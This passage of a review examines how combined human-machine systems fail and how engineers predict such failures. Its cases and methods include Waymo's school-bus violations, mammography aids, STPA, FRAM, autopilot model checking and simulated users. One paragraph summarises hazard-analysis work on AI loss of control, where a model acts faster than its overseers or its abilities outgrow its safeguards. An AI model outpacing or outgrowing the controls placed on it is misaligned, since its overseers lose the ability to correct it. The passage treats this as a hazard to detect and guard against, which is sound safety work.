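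The car's first action was correct, but the human assistant's answer then led it to break the law. When designers have a machine pass an exception to a person, they expect the person to handle it better than the machine would. The NTSB has published only preliminary facts and has not determined why the assistant gave that answer. Koopman expected the final report to take 12 to 24 months (*NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*).

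Waymo's cars already had a feature meant to keep them from blocking buses and other priority vehicles when, in August 2025, the company released software with a new method of predicting what other road users would do. After the update, the software sometimes calculated that a car waiting for a school bus was in the bus's way, and the car drove on, according to Waymo's filing with the US road safety regulator, NHTSA (*Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084*, 2025). The feature had not caused this behaviour before.

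Waymo linked 12 police citations to the fault over about seven weeks. Its cars were driving roughly two million miles a week at the time (NHTSA, 2025), so there was about one citation per 1.2 million miles. Police don't cite every violation, but a fault that appears this rarely is hard to find by test driving.

Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that Waymo finished updating its cars on 17 November 2025 and believed they now handled school buses better than human drivers. The Austin school district nevertheless reported five more incidents that month. In November 2026 the regulator opened an inquiry into whether the fix had worked, because most of the incidents it knew of had happened after the update, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026).

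The January incident suggests why this may be difficult to judge. The update could have worked as Waymo intended and still not prevented that violation, because the car did wait but then acted on an assistant's wrong answer. A count of violations combines software faults with assistants' mistakes, which have to be fixed separately.

### Perrow's normal accidents

After studying Three Mile Island, the sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that two properties together make serious accidents unavoidable in some systems. Interactive complexity means that parts can affect each other in ways that designers did not plan and operators cannot readily see. Tight coupling means that one event quickly leads to the next, leaving people little time to think. Perrow called these accidents "normal" because they follow from the system's structure, not because they are common.

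He also thought complexity and tight coupling require contradictory things of operators. In a complex system, operators need freedom to investigate and improvise, while in a tightly coupled one they need to carry out fixed procedures at once. Adding safety devices may not help, since each one is another part that can interact with the rest.

| Case | Interaction | Time to respond |
| --- | --- | --- |
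| 737 MAX | One bad sensor set off MCAS and several other warnings | About five seconds between pushes |
| Tornado | A normal descent and a missing reply together looked like an attack | About a minute |
| Flash Crash | A sales program reacted to trading that its own sales had encouraged | Seconds to minutes |
| Waymo software, 2025 | A new prediction method triggered an older feature | Nobody was in a position to respond |
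| Waymo's remote assistant, 2026 | No hidden interaction known so far | The car had stopped and could wait |

Perrow's account fits the Flash Crash best. The five-second pause resembles a test of his theory, because it briefly loosened the coupling and prices then recovered. His account fits the remote assistant case worst because, on the facts known so far, a person with no obvious reason to hurry gave a wrong answer to a simple question.

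The theory's claim that these accidents were unavoidable is less convincing. Boeing could have simulated a failed sensor with all the warnings it would trigger, and the US Army already knew that the Patriot misclassified aircraft. Engineers can also use a method called model checking to search a cockpit design for unexpected interactions.

Hopkins objected in 1999 that Perrow had not defined his two properties precisely enough to measure. If analysts judge a system complex only after it has failed in a complicated way, the theory cannot forecast much. Even with good measurements, the theory would identify which kinds of systems are likely to have such accidents, but not when the accidents would occur or what people would do.

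### Who gets the blame

Accident reports also affect whom the public holds responsible. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argued that blame for a failure in an automated system tends to fall on the nearest human, even one who had little control over it. She called this person a "moral crumple zone" because they absorb the blame and so protect the technology and the company behind it, as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a collision to protect the people inside.

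After the Austin incident, for example, the NTSB reported the assistant's wrong answer in a preliminary notice and said that it was still looking for the cause. In March 2026 the trade magazine School Bus Fleet nevertheless ran the headline *NTSB Determines Human Error Led to Waymo's Illegal School Bus Passing* (2026). The answer matters, but so might the pictures the assistant received, the wording of the question, and Waymo's decision to let one answer release the car.

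The aftermath of a fatal crash in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018 fits Elish's argument more closely. An Uber test car struck and killed a pedestrian while its safety driver was looking at a phone. The NTSB blamed the driver's inattention but also found that Uber had assessed risks poorly and supervised its drivers inadequately. Prosecutors decided that Uber was not criminally liable, but the driver later pleaded guilty to endangerment.

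The operator does not always get the blame. After the MAX crashes, much of it fell on Boeing, which in 2021 agreed to pay more than $2.5 billion to resolve a criminal charge. Elish based her argument on a few chosen cases, so it identifies a risk in how people explain accidents but does not show how common the problem is. The nearest human is also sometimes at fault. The Uber driver could have watched the road, although Bainbridge's point about long, uneventful monitoring suggests that many people in that seat would eventually have looked away.

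### What a collection of accidents leaves out

Investigators choose cases because something went wrong, so their reports can't show how often people and machines work well together. *Ironies of artificial intelligence* cites a count of 26 accidents at major airlines between 1972 and 2013, fewer than one a year, in which pilots struggled to understand or work with automation. The count leaves out flights on which pilots noticed a fault and corrected it, which rarely lead to a public inquiry. The successful Lion Air crew, for example, are known mainly because the same plane crashed the next day.

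The Austin incident shows the same problem on a smaller scale. Five cars with human drivers passed the bus during the same stop, so a person driving the Waymo car might well have passed it too. The NTSB is investigating Waymo's cars, not those drivers. To tell whether the combined system is safer than a person alone, researchers would have to compare how often each passes a stopped school bus.

Knowing the outcome also distorts judgement. Fischhoff (1975) gave people accounts of historical events and told some of them how the events had ended. Those people thought the reported ending had been more likely than the others did, and they were largely unaware that knowing it had influenced them. Experts can be affected too. Caplan, Posner and Cheney (1991) asked 112 anaesthetists to review cases in which a patient had been injured. When the injury was changed from temporary to permanent but the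 care stayed the same, the share of "appropriate" ratings for the care fell by 31 percentage points.

An investigator who knows that the Tornado was friendly can easily see what its flight path meant. The Patriot crew had to interpret the path without knowing what the object was, and if it had been a missile, waiting could have killed them. Hindsight is less of a problem for the NTSB's criticism of Boeing. The NTSB compared the simulator tests with the warnings that a failed sensor was bound to produce, and Boeing could have made the same comparison before either crash.

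Aviation is also the strongest evidence against general pessimism about combined systems. Barnett and Reig Torra (2024), in *Airline safety*, estimated that the risk of death worldwide fell from 1 in 350,000 passenger boardings in 1968–1977 to 1 in 13.7 million in 2018–2022, a period that includes both MAX crashes. Cockpit automation spread in the intervening decades, but engines, weather forecasting and air traffic control also improved, among other things, so the figures do not isolate what pilots contribute. They show that the overall risk from a complicated system of people and machines can become very low and fairly predictable.

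Some researchers who study high-reliability organisations, such as aircraft carriers and air traffic control centres, attribute good safety records to constant training, open reporting of mistakes and backup from colleagues. Airlines share these practices. They also fly a small number of aircraft types with standard procedures, so a lesson from one crash can apply to thousands of planes. After the MAX crashes, Boeing changed MCAS to compare both sensors and to act only once each time the readings rose too high, and US regulators allowed the plane to fly again in November 2020. But a good safety record applies only to the combination of people and machine that produced it. Earlier 737s had flown for decades with experienced pilots when Boeing added MCAS, which most of those pilots had never heard of.

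## Engineering methods for finding failures in advance

Boeing's safety assessment of the 737 MAX depended on an assumption about how pilots would respond to a fault. Engineers have several methods for examining such assumptions before anyone uses a system, and these methods differ in their inputs and outputs.

| Method | What the analyst supplies | What the method produces |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Human reliability analysis | A list of tasks and the conditions in which people do them | A probability of error for each task |
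| Reliability model of a person and a machine | Both parties' error rates on each kind of case, and the person's response to the machine | A failure rate for the combined system |
| Hazard analysis | A description of who or what controls or affects what | A list of dangerous situations and how they could arise |
| Formal verification | A precise model of the machine and of what its operator does or believes | A sequence of events that leads to a problem, or a proof that the model contains none |

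### Human reliability analysis

A risk assessment for a nuclear plant requires the probability that equipment will fail and the probability that the control-room crew will fail to respond correctly. Analysts use human reliability analysis to estimate the crew's probability of failure. They define a failure, such as not isolating a damaged steam generator in time, then rate the conditions that affect it, such as the time available and the quality of the instruments. The method converts these ratings into an error probability.

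One of the simpler methods, known as ASEP, adds two numbers:

probability of failure = probability of a wrong diagnosis + probability of a mistake in carrying out the response

The diagnosis number comes mainly from a curve that falls as the crew has more time. It is zero if the analyst decides that the crew has nothing left to diagnose.

*The International HRA Empirical Study* (2014), a report from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), compares such predictions with what crews did. Thirteen teams of analysts predicted how 14 licensed crews would perform in a full-scale simulator at Halden, Norway. The crews did not know the scenarios beforehand, and the staff who assessed their performance did not see the predictions.

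In one scenario, a tube ruptured in a steam generator and the crew had to identify and isolate the damaged generator. Every crew managed this in the simple version. In the complex version, the radiation readings that would normally help identify the generator also failed, and 7 of the 14 crews failed the task. One team of analysts had put the probability of failure at 2%. Another team had predicted a 2.5% probability of failure for a different action, and every crew that faced it failed. The crews had to keep interpreting the state of the plant as they worked through the emergency procedures, but both teams used ASEP and assumed that crews following the procedures had nothing left to diagnose.

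Many other teams also underestimated the difficulty of the hardest actions. Even excluding the highest and lowest estimates for each action, the predictions for the tube-rupture scenarios differed by up to a factor of 100. No method was consistently cautious or optimistic, so a regulator could not correct for a known bias. The predictions were better at ranking actions by difficulty. Together, they put the four hardest tube-rupture actions in roughly the right order, although individual teams often got the order wrong.

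Some predictions were too pessimistic. In a scenario where the plant lost its feedwater, most teams assumed that a crew that failed to start emergency cooling early would probably also fail to start it later. Seven of the ten crews analysed missed the early deadline, but new information from the plant gave them a chance to recover, and all seven started cooling before the reactor core would have been damaged. The NRC report concludes that all the methods need to account better for how one action affects the next.

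The simulator is a weak test of predictions about easy tasks. If none of 14 crews fails, the 90% range for the true failure probability runs from about 0.01% to 13%, so almost any prediction fits. The crews also varied more than most of the methods allow for, even though they followed the same procedures.

A follow-up study in the United States examined whether analysts agree when they use the same method. In *Lessons Learned from the US HRA Empirical Study* (Liao, Forester and colleagues, 2014), nine teams predicted the performance of four crews. For most actions, teams using the same method gave estimates within about a factor of ten of each other. Most teams also ranked the actions correctly, but many again underestimated the difficulty of the hardest one, which all four crews failed. Some of the analysts had taken part in the earlier study, and this time the teams could visit the plant,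 so analysts without those advantages might agree less.

A factor of ten is the difference between a crew that fails once in 100 attempts and one that fails once in ten. Liao and colleagues attribute much of the disagreement to choices that the methods leave to the analyst, such as whether to allow for a crew correcting its own mistake. Studying the task in more detail helped analysts understand it but did not always improve their estimates.

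### A reliability model for computer-aided mammography

Most human reliability methods do not account for whether people and machines fail on the same cases. *Human-machine diversity in the use of computerised advisory systems* (Strigini, Povyakalo and Alberdi, 2003) includes this in its model of an early aid for breast screening. The aid marks suspicious areas and a human reader decides, as with the radiologist's classifier.

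Suppose, with invented numbers, that the reader alone misses 20% of cancers, the aid leaves 10% unmarked, and the reader recalls every patient whose cancer the aid marks. The pair then misses a cancer only when both miss it. If their errors are independent, they miss 0.20 × 0.10 = 2% of cancers.

But some cancers are hard for both to see, especially when overlap is high because both use the same image. Half the cancers might be easy and half hard:

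| Cancers | Reader misses | Aid misses | Both miss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Easy half | 5% | 2% | 0.1% |
| Hard half | 35% | 18% | 6.3% |
| All | 20% | 10% | 3.2% |

The average error rates have not changed, and within each half the errors are still independent. Yet the pair misses 3.2% of cancers instead of 2%. In general,

share that both miss = (reader's miss rate × aid's miss rate) + covariance

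The covariance is the excess joint error described earlier, here 1.2 percentage points. It is positive because the reader and the aid both miss hard cancers more often than easy ones.

This calculation assumes that the reader searches an unmarked scan as carefully as before. If the lack of a mark falsely reassures the reader, they might miss 50% of the unmarked hard cancers instead of 35%. The pair then misses 0.5 × (0.05 × 0.02) + 0.5 × (0.50 × 0.18), or about 4.6%. That is still far lower than the reader's miss rate when working alone, but more than twice what a hospital would expect if it multiplied the results of the two component tests.

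Strigini and colleagues doubted that readers first look for suspicious features and then judge them in two separate steps, so they also proposed a more general model. For each class of cases, it uses the reader's miss rate when the aid marks the cancer and when it does not:

system's miss rate = sum over classes of [share of cancers in the class × (reader's miss rate if marked × share marked + reader's miss rate if unmarked × share unmarked)]

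They illustrated it with hypothetical figures.

| Cancers | Share of all cancers | Aid misses | Reader misses if marked | Reader misses if unmarked |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Easy | 90% | 7% | 14% | 18% |
| Hard | 10% | 41% | 40% | 90% |

With these figures, the pair misses 18.9% of cancers. Cutting the aid's misses on easy cancers by 90% lowers this only to 18.7%, because the marks barely change what the reader does with easy cancers. The same improvement on the much rarer hard cancers lowers it to 17.1%. Even a perfect aid would leave 16.6% of cancers missed, because readers sometimes dismiss a cancer that the aid has marked.

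The model can also adjust trial results to ordinary practice. In a trial where 20% of the cancers were hard instead of 10%, the same pair would miss 23.5%. A hospital that knew its mix of cases could recalculate the miss rate, provided readers behaved as they had in the trial.

That condition may not hold, because readers may become less careful as the aid improves. Strigini and colleagues accept that this limits the model to fairly small changes. They reply that realistic trials are sometimes infeasible, and that the model at least lets an analyst include what is known about how people adapt.

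A later analysis of real data supports their concern about hard cases. Povyakalo, Alberdi and colleagues (2013), in *How to discriminate between computer-aided and computer-hindered decisions*, re-examined a study in which 50 readers judged 180 mammograms both with and without an aid. Sixty of the mammograms showed cancer. The original study had found no significant average effect, but the reanalysis found effects in opposite directions:

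- The 44 readers who were less good at telling cancers from healthy scans recalled 1.6 percentage points more of the 45 easier cancers with the aid (95% confidence interval 0.3 to 2.8).
- The six best readers recalled 14.5 points fewer of the 15 harder cancers with the aid (3.4 to 25.7).

The aid correctly marked 82% of the easier cancers but only 27% of the harder ones, so it was least helpful for the cancers that readers most needed help finding.

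The result for the best readers comes from six people and 15 cancers, and the researchers chose the dividing lines after seeing the results. They also identified the best readers partly from the same unaided readings that served as the baseline, so readers who had been lucky in that session would seem to get worse with the aid. Povyakalo and colleagues think this had little effect, because a reader's overall ability was weakly related to the share of cancers they found.

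They also cite experiments that used many cancers the aid had failed to mark correctly, including Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues' *Effects of incorrect CAD output on human decision making in mammography*. Readers in those experiments found significantly fewer cancers with the aid than without it. Together, the studies are good evidence that an aid can make skilled readers worse on some cases, but the size of the effect in ordinary screening is uncertain.

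### Hazard analysis with STPA

Hazard analysis can start without the error rates that a reliability model needs, which nobody has while a system is still being designed. System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), developed by the engineers Nancy Leveson and John Thomas, treats an accident as a failure of control, which can happen even when every part works as designed.

*From Silos to Systems* (Rismani, Dobbe and Moon, 2024) applies STPA to a program under development in the Netherlands that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, in premature babies. The program alerts a clinician, who makes the final decision. The entries below illustrate how the four steps work for a system of this kind and are not the paper's findings.

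1. **Define the losses and hazards.** The loss is serious harm to a baby. One hazard is that a baby with sepsis goes without treatment.
2. **Draw the control structure.** The clinician controls the treatment and receives feedback from examinations, laboratory results and the program's alerts. The diagram also records the clinician's "process model", which here is what the clinician believes about the baby's condition.
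3. **List the unsafe control actions.** The analyst takes each action, such as giving antibiotics, and asks how it could be unsafe.
4. **Work out the loss scenarios.** For each unsafe action, the analyst looks for circumstances that could lead someone to take it.

For antibiotics, the third step might produce this list:

| Type of unsafe action | Example |
| --- | --- |
| Not taken when needed | A baby with sepsis receives no antibiotics |
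| Taken when not needed | A healthy baby receives antibiotics |
| Taken at the wrong time | Treatment starts hours too late |
| Stopped too soon or continued too long | Treatment ends before the infection clears |

In the fourth step, the analyst asks why treatment might start too late. Perhaps the program has received no new readings for several hours, but its screen looks the same as it would for a healthy baby. The clinician might then take the absence of an alert as reassurance, which is automation bias. To address this, the analyst can require the screen to show the time of the latest reading. The analyst can see that this requirement is sensible without knowing how often clinicians would make the mistake.

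STPA can find problems that inspecting each part separately would miss. In *Hazard Management in Robot-Assisted Mammography Support* (2026), Stefanakos, Bradley and colleagues applied STPA and a second method, SHARD, to a prototype two-armed robot. The robot supports patients who cannot hold the position needed for a mammogram, since staff cannot hold them during the X-ray because of the radiation. Many of the hazards came from mistimed actions or from people misreading the robot's state, rather than from broken parts. The team added requirements that make safety depend less on a person's timing. Because the robot is still a prototype, nobody can yet compare the list of hazards with what happens in a clinic.

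According to *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025), Google reported a test on software already in use, in which two of its engineers worked part-time for five months and found defects whose early discovery would probably have prevented at least four major incidents. This is encouraging for such a small effort, but the claim about prevention is a judgement made in hindsight, and the result doesn't show how many hazards the engineers missed.

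Recent work extends STPA to advanced AI. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) suggests that actions with the wrong timing or duration may be especially hard to deal with, because an AI can act much faster than the person controlling it. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) considers the hazard that a model's abilities outgrow its safeguards. The resulting requirement is that the system detect the mismatch, then either strengthen the safeguards or restrict what the model may do. Engineers can state this requirement without predicting when the mismatch will occur, but to meet it they must be able to measure the model's abilities.

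Rismani and colleagues found that the steps of STPA apply to AI with some adaptation. One difficulty is that people often disagree about what counts as harm from an AI system, whereas everyone agrees that a plane crash is a loss.

### FRAM and agreement between analysts

Erik Hollnagel, one of the two researchers who proposed studying joint cognitive systems, developed the Functional Resonance Analysis Method (FRAM). A FRAM analyst describes how people do the work on an ordinary day, rather than looking for unsafe control actions as an STPA analyst does. The analyst lists the functions involved, such as taking a blood sample or reading an alert, and describes the input, output, preconditions, resources, controls and timing of each. The output of one function can be the input or precondition of another.

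The analyst then looks for ways normal variations could combine. For example, a nurse on a busy ward takes a blood sample an hour late, the program updates its prediction only when the result arrives, and the doctor who knows the baby has just gone home. None of these is an error or even unusual, but together they could delay treatment. FRAM is well suited to finding such combinations, but gives less guidance on where to stop, because almost any function can vary.

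There is little evidence for either method that different analysts would find the same hazards. Neither Rismani and colleagues nor Stefanakos and colleagues had a second team repeat their analyses independently. Other fields offer limited material for comparison, and *Systematic review of prospective hazard analysis in radiation therapy* includes only six studies that used STPA.

Suppose two teams analysed the sepsis program separately and each listed 50 hazards, but only 10 appeared on both lists. All 90 hazards could be real, in which case each team would have missed 40. It would therefore be dangerous to treat either list as complete. STPA's fixed steps might keep such gaps small, but this would have to be tested with separate teams.

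### Model checking with a model of the pilot

Model checking makes finding failures less dependent on an analyst's imagination. The analyst describes a system as a set of possible states and the events that move it from one state to another. A program then checks every state that those events can produce.

In *Using model checking to help discover mode confusions and other automation surprises*, Rushby (2002) applied this method to an incident from a NASA study of airline crews in flight simulators. The captain of a simulated MD-88 set the autopilot to climb to 5,000 feet and level off. Near that altitude, the autopilot switched itself to a levelling-off mode and disarmed "capture", the setting that limits the climb. A tenth of a second later, the captain adjusted the rate of climb. This cancelled the levelling-off mode, and with capture disarmed, nothing limited the climb. The plane passed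 5,000 feet and levelled off at about 5,500 after the captain intervened.

Rushby described the autopilot with two variables, its mode and whether capture was armed. A third variable represented whether the pilot believed that the plane would stop at the chosen altitude. With four modes and two values for each of the other variables, there are 4 × 2 × 2 = 16 conceivable combinations. The program had to check that the pilot expected the plane to level off exactly when the autopilot was set to do so. It took a quarter of a second to find this sequence:

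| Event | Autopilot mode | Capture | Will the plane level off? | Does the pilot expect it to? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Start | Climb at a set rate | Not armed | No | No |
| Pilot arms capture | Climb at a set rate | Armed | Yes | Yes |
| Plane nears the chosen altitude | Levelling off | Not armed | Yes | Yes |
| Pilot selects a rate of climb | Climb at a set rate | Not armed | No | Yes |

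Leveson and Palmer had already found this problem by hand and proposed a change to the design. When Rushby ran the program on the changed design, it found a mismatch they had not reported, in which selecting "altitude hold" disarmed capture without the pilot expecting it. Correcting that exposed another. After one more change, the program searched all seven combinations that could still occur and found no errors.

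Rushby also modeled a forgetful pilot by adding an event that could reverse the pilot's belief at any moment, and many mismatches appeared. The next version had a light that showed whether capture was armed, and a pilot who checked it before every action. No action by this pilot led to a surprise. The result supports adding the light, but only for pilots who always look at it.

A simulator test uses real pilots but can cover only a few of the possible sequences of events, while a model checker covers all of them but uses a very simple model of the pilot. *Example of a Complementary Use of Model Checking and Agent-Based Simulation* (Gelman, Feigh and Rushby, 2013) combines model checking with a simulation of pilots and automation over time, to use the strengths of both methods.

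The MD-88 case shows that model checking can reproduce a known problem and find others in a proposed repair. The case is weaker evidence about real cockpits, because Rushby did not know whether the model matched the actual autopilot. The method also does not cover other causes of error, such as too many demands on a pilot's attention.

### Adding probabilities for error and fatigue

A probabilistic model checker uses the chance of each event to calculate how likely a failure is, whereas an ordinary model checker treats a lapse as either possible or impossible. In an invented example, an operator checks ten alerts from a machine. A fresh operator misses 2% of alerts and a tired one misses 10%. After each alert, a fresh operator has a 10% chance of becoming tired and staying tired. An operator who starts fresh has about a 37% chance of missing at least one alert, compared with 18% for an operator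 who never tires. An engineer could use the same model to compare a break after five alerts with a break after eight.

Feng and colleagues used this approach in 2016 to plan drone missions. Their model included an operator whose performance depended on skill, workload and fatigue. Calinescu and colleagues later extended probabilistic models to systems in which a neural network interprets the surroundings. A neural network is usually too large to describe state by state, so they represented it by how often it had confused one situation with another in tests. One of their examples was a car that monitors whether its driver is paying attention.

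These calculations are exact for the numbers the engineer puts in, but those numbers may be wrong. A network's errors in testing may not match its errors on the road, and an operator's fatigue is harder to measure than either.

### The assumed person

All these methods require the analyst to assume something about the people involved, for example that a control-room crew has nothing left to diagnose or that a pilot always checks a light. If the assumption is wrong, the predicted failure rate can be off by a large factor, as the Halden study found.

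Rushby replies that the aim of model checking is to find designs that could lead to error, not to describe how any particular pilot thinks. A plausible belief, perhaps taken from a training manual, is enough to show that the autopilot could surprise someone who holds it. The designer can then fix the problem without knowing how many pilots hold that belief. The same argument applies to STPA and FRAM, which can reveal a hazard without predicting how often it will occur.

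This is a good reason to take seriously a hazard that an analyst finds, but it gives no assurance about hazards that the analysis misses. A model checker that reports no errors has ruled them out only for the pilot in the model. A hospital with a list of 100 hazards also needs at least a rough idea of how often each one occurs to decide which to fix first.

The two kinds of method can therefore support each other. An STPA analyst could identify, before any reader had used the aid, the hazard that readers may be falsely reassured when it marks nothing. The reliability model would then show that the hospital needs to measure how often readers miss hard cancers that the aid leaves unmarked. That figure has to come from readers working with the aid, or from a model trained on records of such work.

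## Computer models that stand in for the human

A hospital that can't yet test a new classifier with its radiologists could test it with a computer model of a radiologist. Rushby's simulated pilot, which had a single belief about the autopilot, was a very small model of this kind. Fuller models fall into three main types.

| Kind of model | Source of its behaviour | What it usually predicts |
| --- | --- | --- |
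| Cognitive model | Stated rules about memory, attention and learning | The average person, or one person after fitting to their record |
| Model trained on human choices | Records of experiments | A person's next choice, given their earlier ones |
| Language model prompted to play a user | General training and a written role | How often a group of users will succeed |

The hospital wants a harder prediction, which is how people will react to a machine that nobody has used yet.

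### Models with a stated mechanism

The psychologist John Anderson and colleagues developed ACT-R, which represents the mind as separate modules for seeing, remembering and acting, coordinated by if-then rules. Each step takes time, so a simulated operator can respond too late, as a real one can.

Instance-based learning, which Cleotilde Gonzalez and colleagues introduced in 2003, uses ACT-R's equations for memory to predict choices. It assumes that people expect from an option what it gave them on the occasions they remember, and that they remember recent and frequent occasions best. In a simplified version without random noise,

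strength of a memory = sum of 1/√(days since each occasion)

Suppose a radiologist has followed the classifier's mark three times. The mark was right nine days ago and four days ago, and wrong yesterday. The memory of success has a strength of 1/3 + 1/2 = 0.83, and the memory of failure has a strength of 1. The model predicts that the radiologist will give the next mark a 45% chance (0.83/1.83) of being right, although two of the three marks were right. After 100 days without another mark, all three memories are old and the expectation rises to 66%.

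This kind of model can forecast reliance on a new machine from the machine's pattern of errors. An analyst can also fit it to one person by adjusting how fast memories fade. But the analyst has to decide which cases the person will treat as similar. Reliance will fall much further if a wrong mark on a faint mass also makes the radiologist doubt marks on calcium deposits, and the memory equation can't be used to predict whether it will.

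### Centaur

Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025), in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, used data instead of a stated mechanism to model human choices. They collected 160 psychology experiments, in which about 60,000 people made more than 10 million choices, and wrote each experiment out as text. They then trained Meta's language model Llama 3.1 70B to predict the choices and named the result Centaur.

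The researchers kept a tenth of the participants out of the training data. Centaur typically gave a probability of 64% to the choice a person actually made, compared with 56% for Llama without the extra training and 57% for specialised cognitive models, such as models of learning from reward. These percentages are converted from the published scores. Centaur beat the specialised model in all but one experiment.

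Centaur also did well on an experiment with three options, although the otherwise similar experiments in its training data never had three. It typically gave a probability of 66% to the option people chose, while the specialised model gave 38%, barely above the 33% expected from guessing. A model with a stated mechanism can therefore still predict poorly in a new situation.

These figures are for predictions of a person's next choice from their earlier choices in the same experiment. Binz and colleagues also ran Centaur without human choices to guide it. In one task, it reproduced the range of learning strategies found among people, not only the average. In another, it predicted people's moves better than an artificial agent's moves, as human participants had.

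Critics accept much of this predictive success but dispute what it means. In *Not Even Wrong*, Pirolli (2025) argues that Centaur leads towards "a unified model of behavior sans cognition". *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) raises theoretical concerns about inferring matching mental processes from matching behaviour. A hospital that only wants a forecast could ignore this dispute if it had evidence from a similar setting. But no machine gave advice in the tests described above, and without a known mechanism there is little reason to expect Centaur to be as accurate for radiologists reading a classifier's marks.

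### Members of the public with medical chatbots

The clearest test of simulated users is in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* by Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026). They gave 1,298 UK adults descriptions of someone falling ill at home, drawn from ten scenarios. Participants chose one of five actions, from self-care to calling an ambulance, and named the medical conditions behind their choice. Three doctors had agreed on the right action for each scenario, and four others had listed the relevant conditions.

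The researchers randomly assigned participants to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or any source they would normally use at home, which was mostly internet search or trusted websites. They also gave the scenarios directly to the chatbots, and later replaced the participants with simulated patients.

| Who answered | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right action |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chatbots alone | 94.9% | 56.3% |
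| Simulated patients with chatbots | 60.7% | 57.3% |
| People with chatbots | Under 34.5% | Under 44.2% |

People without an assigned chatbot chose the right action about as often as people with one, but their odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high.

The scoring may exaggerate the gap between chatbots and people in naming conditions. An answer counted as correct if it included one correct condition, however many wrong ones it also listed. People named only 1.33 conditions on average, so a chatbot that gave a longer list had more chances to be right. Choosing an action doesn't have this problem, and the gap there is smaller. For Llama 3, it is not statistically significant.

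Information was lost in both directions between people and chatbots. The chatbots mentioned a relevant condition in only 66% to 73% of conversations, often because people had left out important symptoms. In 16 of the 30 conversations the researchers read closely, the person's first message gave only part of the necessary information. The chatbots could also be inconsistent. When two people described similar symptoms of bleeding around the brain, one was told to seek emergency care and the other was told to lie down in a dark room.

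Participants then failed to use many of the correct suggestions. About 34% of the conditions the chatbots suggested were correct, compared with 39% of those participants finally named, so participants were only slightly better than chance at picking out the correct suggestions.

Bean and colleagues checked whether cheaper tests would have predicted these results. They tested the chatbots on 236 medical exam questions about the same conditions, but the scores were largely unrelated to how well people did using the chatbots. In several cases, a chatbot scored above 80% on the exam questions while people using it scored below 20% on the matching scenario.

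To simulate patients, the researchers told GPT-4o to act as a patient with no medical knowledge and consult each chatbot. These simulated patients were more successful than people and much too uniform. In 26 of the 30 combinations of scenario and chatbot, either all ten chose the right action or none did. A 10-point difference in their accuracy in choosing an action corresponded to a difference of only 2 to 3 points in people's accuracy. Their accuracy in naming conditions was unrelated to people's.

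Those relationships are imprecise because each chatbot was tested on only ten scenarios. The experiment also tried only one way of simulating patients, used chatbots from 2024 and asked people to imagine being ill. Even so, anyone relying on the simulation would have expected most users to name a relevant condition, but about two-thirds did not.

### ChatBench and its simulated users

*ChatBench* (Chang, Anderson and Hofman, 2025) provides a similar comparison over many more questions. It tested GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-8b, alone and with users, on 396 multiple-choice questions. Kong and colleagues used its data for their estimate of how much people trust an AI.

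The result depended heavily on how the AI was tested alone. Its accuracy on each subject differed from that of people using it by an average of 21 percentage points when it had to reply with a single letter, but by only 10 points when it could answer freely. This supports the earlier suggestion that differences in how Llama was questioned explain much of the disagreement about its accuracy alone.

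Testing the AIs alone also exaggerated the difference between them. On its own, GPT-4o was 25 points more accurate than Llama, but people using it were only 5 to 9 points more accurate than people using Llama. On individual questions, the correlation between the AI's accuracy alone and its users' accuracy was about 0.45. A formula that combined the AI's accuracy with the accuracy of people working alone raised the correlation to only 0.55 to 0.63.

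One reason is that most conversations did not resemble a benchmark test. The user entered the question almost word for word, received an answer and submitted it in only 34% of conversations. Chang and colleagues looked at questions that GPT-4o always answered correctly on its own but that some of its users got wrong. GPT-4o had given those users the right answer in only 36% of conversations, and most of them had asked a different or incomplete question.

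The researchers then built a simulated user by training GPT-4o on real conversations about 237 of the questions and tested it on the other 159. The table shows how closely each method's accuracy on a question correlated with real users' accuracy.

| Method of prediction | Users of GPT-4o | Users of Llama |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI alone, answering freely | 0.49 | 0.61 |
| Simulated user before training | 0.41 | 0.39 |
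| Simulated user after training | 0.63 | 0.65 |

Before training, the simulated user made too few of the mistakes that people make, and it predicted people's use of the AI less well than testing the AI alone did. Training improved its predictions substantially, but for Llama they were only slightly better than those from asking Llama the question directly. The test used new questions but the same two AIs, so it doesn't show how well the simulator would predict people's use of a different AI.

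### Comparisons with newer models

Researchers have since tested simulated users with more capable AI agents. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) had 451 people and 31 language models play customers of an airline or an online shop, served by an agent based on GPT-5.2. The agent completed 63.6% of tasks with people but up to 77.8% with simulated customers. Most general-purpose models made the agent look better than it was with people.

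The simulated customers were too cooperative. They gave order numbers and other details early and rarely complained when the agent made a mistake. GPT-4o was polite in 49% of its messages, compared with 15% for people. In a small trial, Zhou and colleagues told GPT-5-mini about these differences and instructed it to behave more like the people they had observed. Some of its habits became more human, but its forecasts of the agent's success got worse.

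Simulators also represent some people better than others. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) compared simulated users with people from the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. The gap between the agent's success rates with simulated and real users averaged 11.7 points for American speakers of Standard American English and 20.3 points for speakers of African American Vernacular English. Changing only the model that simulated the user moved the agent's success rate by up to 9 points.

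Some of the gap probably comes from how the researchers sorted tasks by difficulty. They classed a task as hardest if the agent failed all five attempts with a simulated user, but an agent with a true success rate of 20% on a task would fail all five about a third of the time. This sorting method can't easily explain why the gap was larger for one group of speakers, since both groups faced the same tasks.

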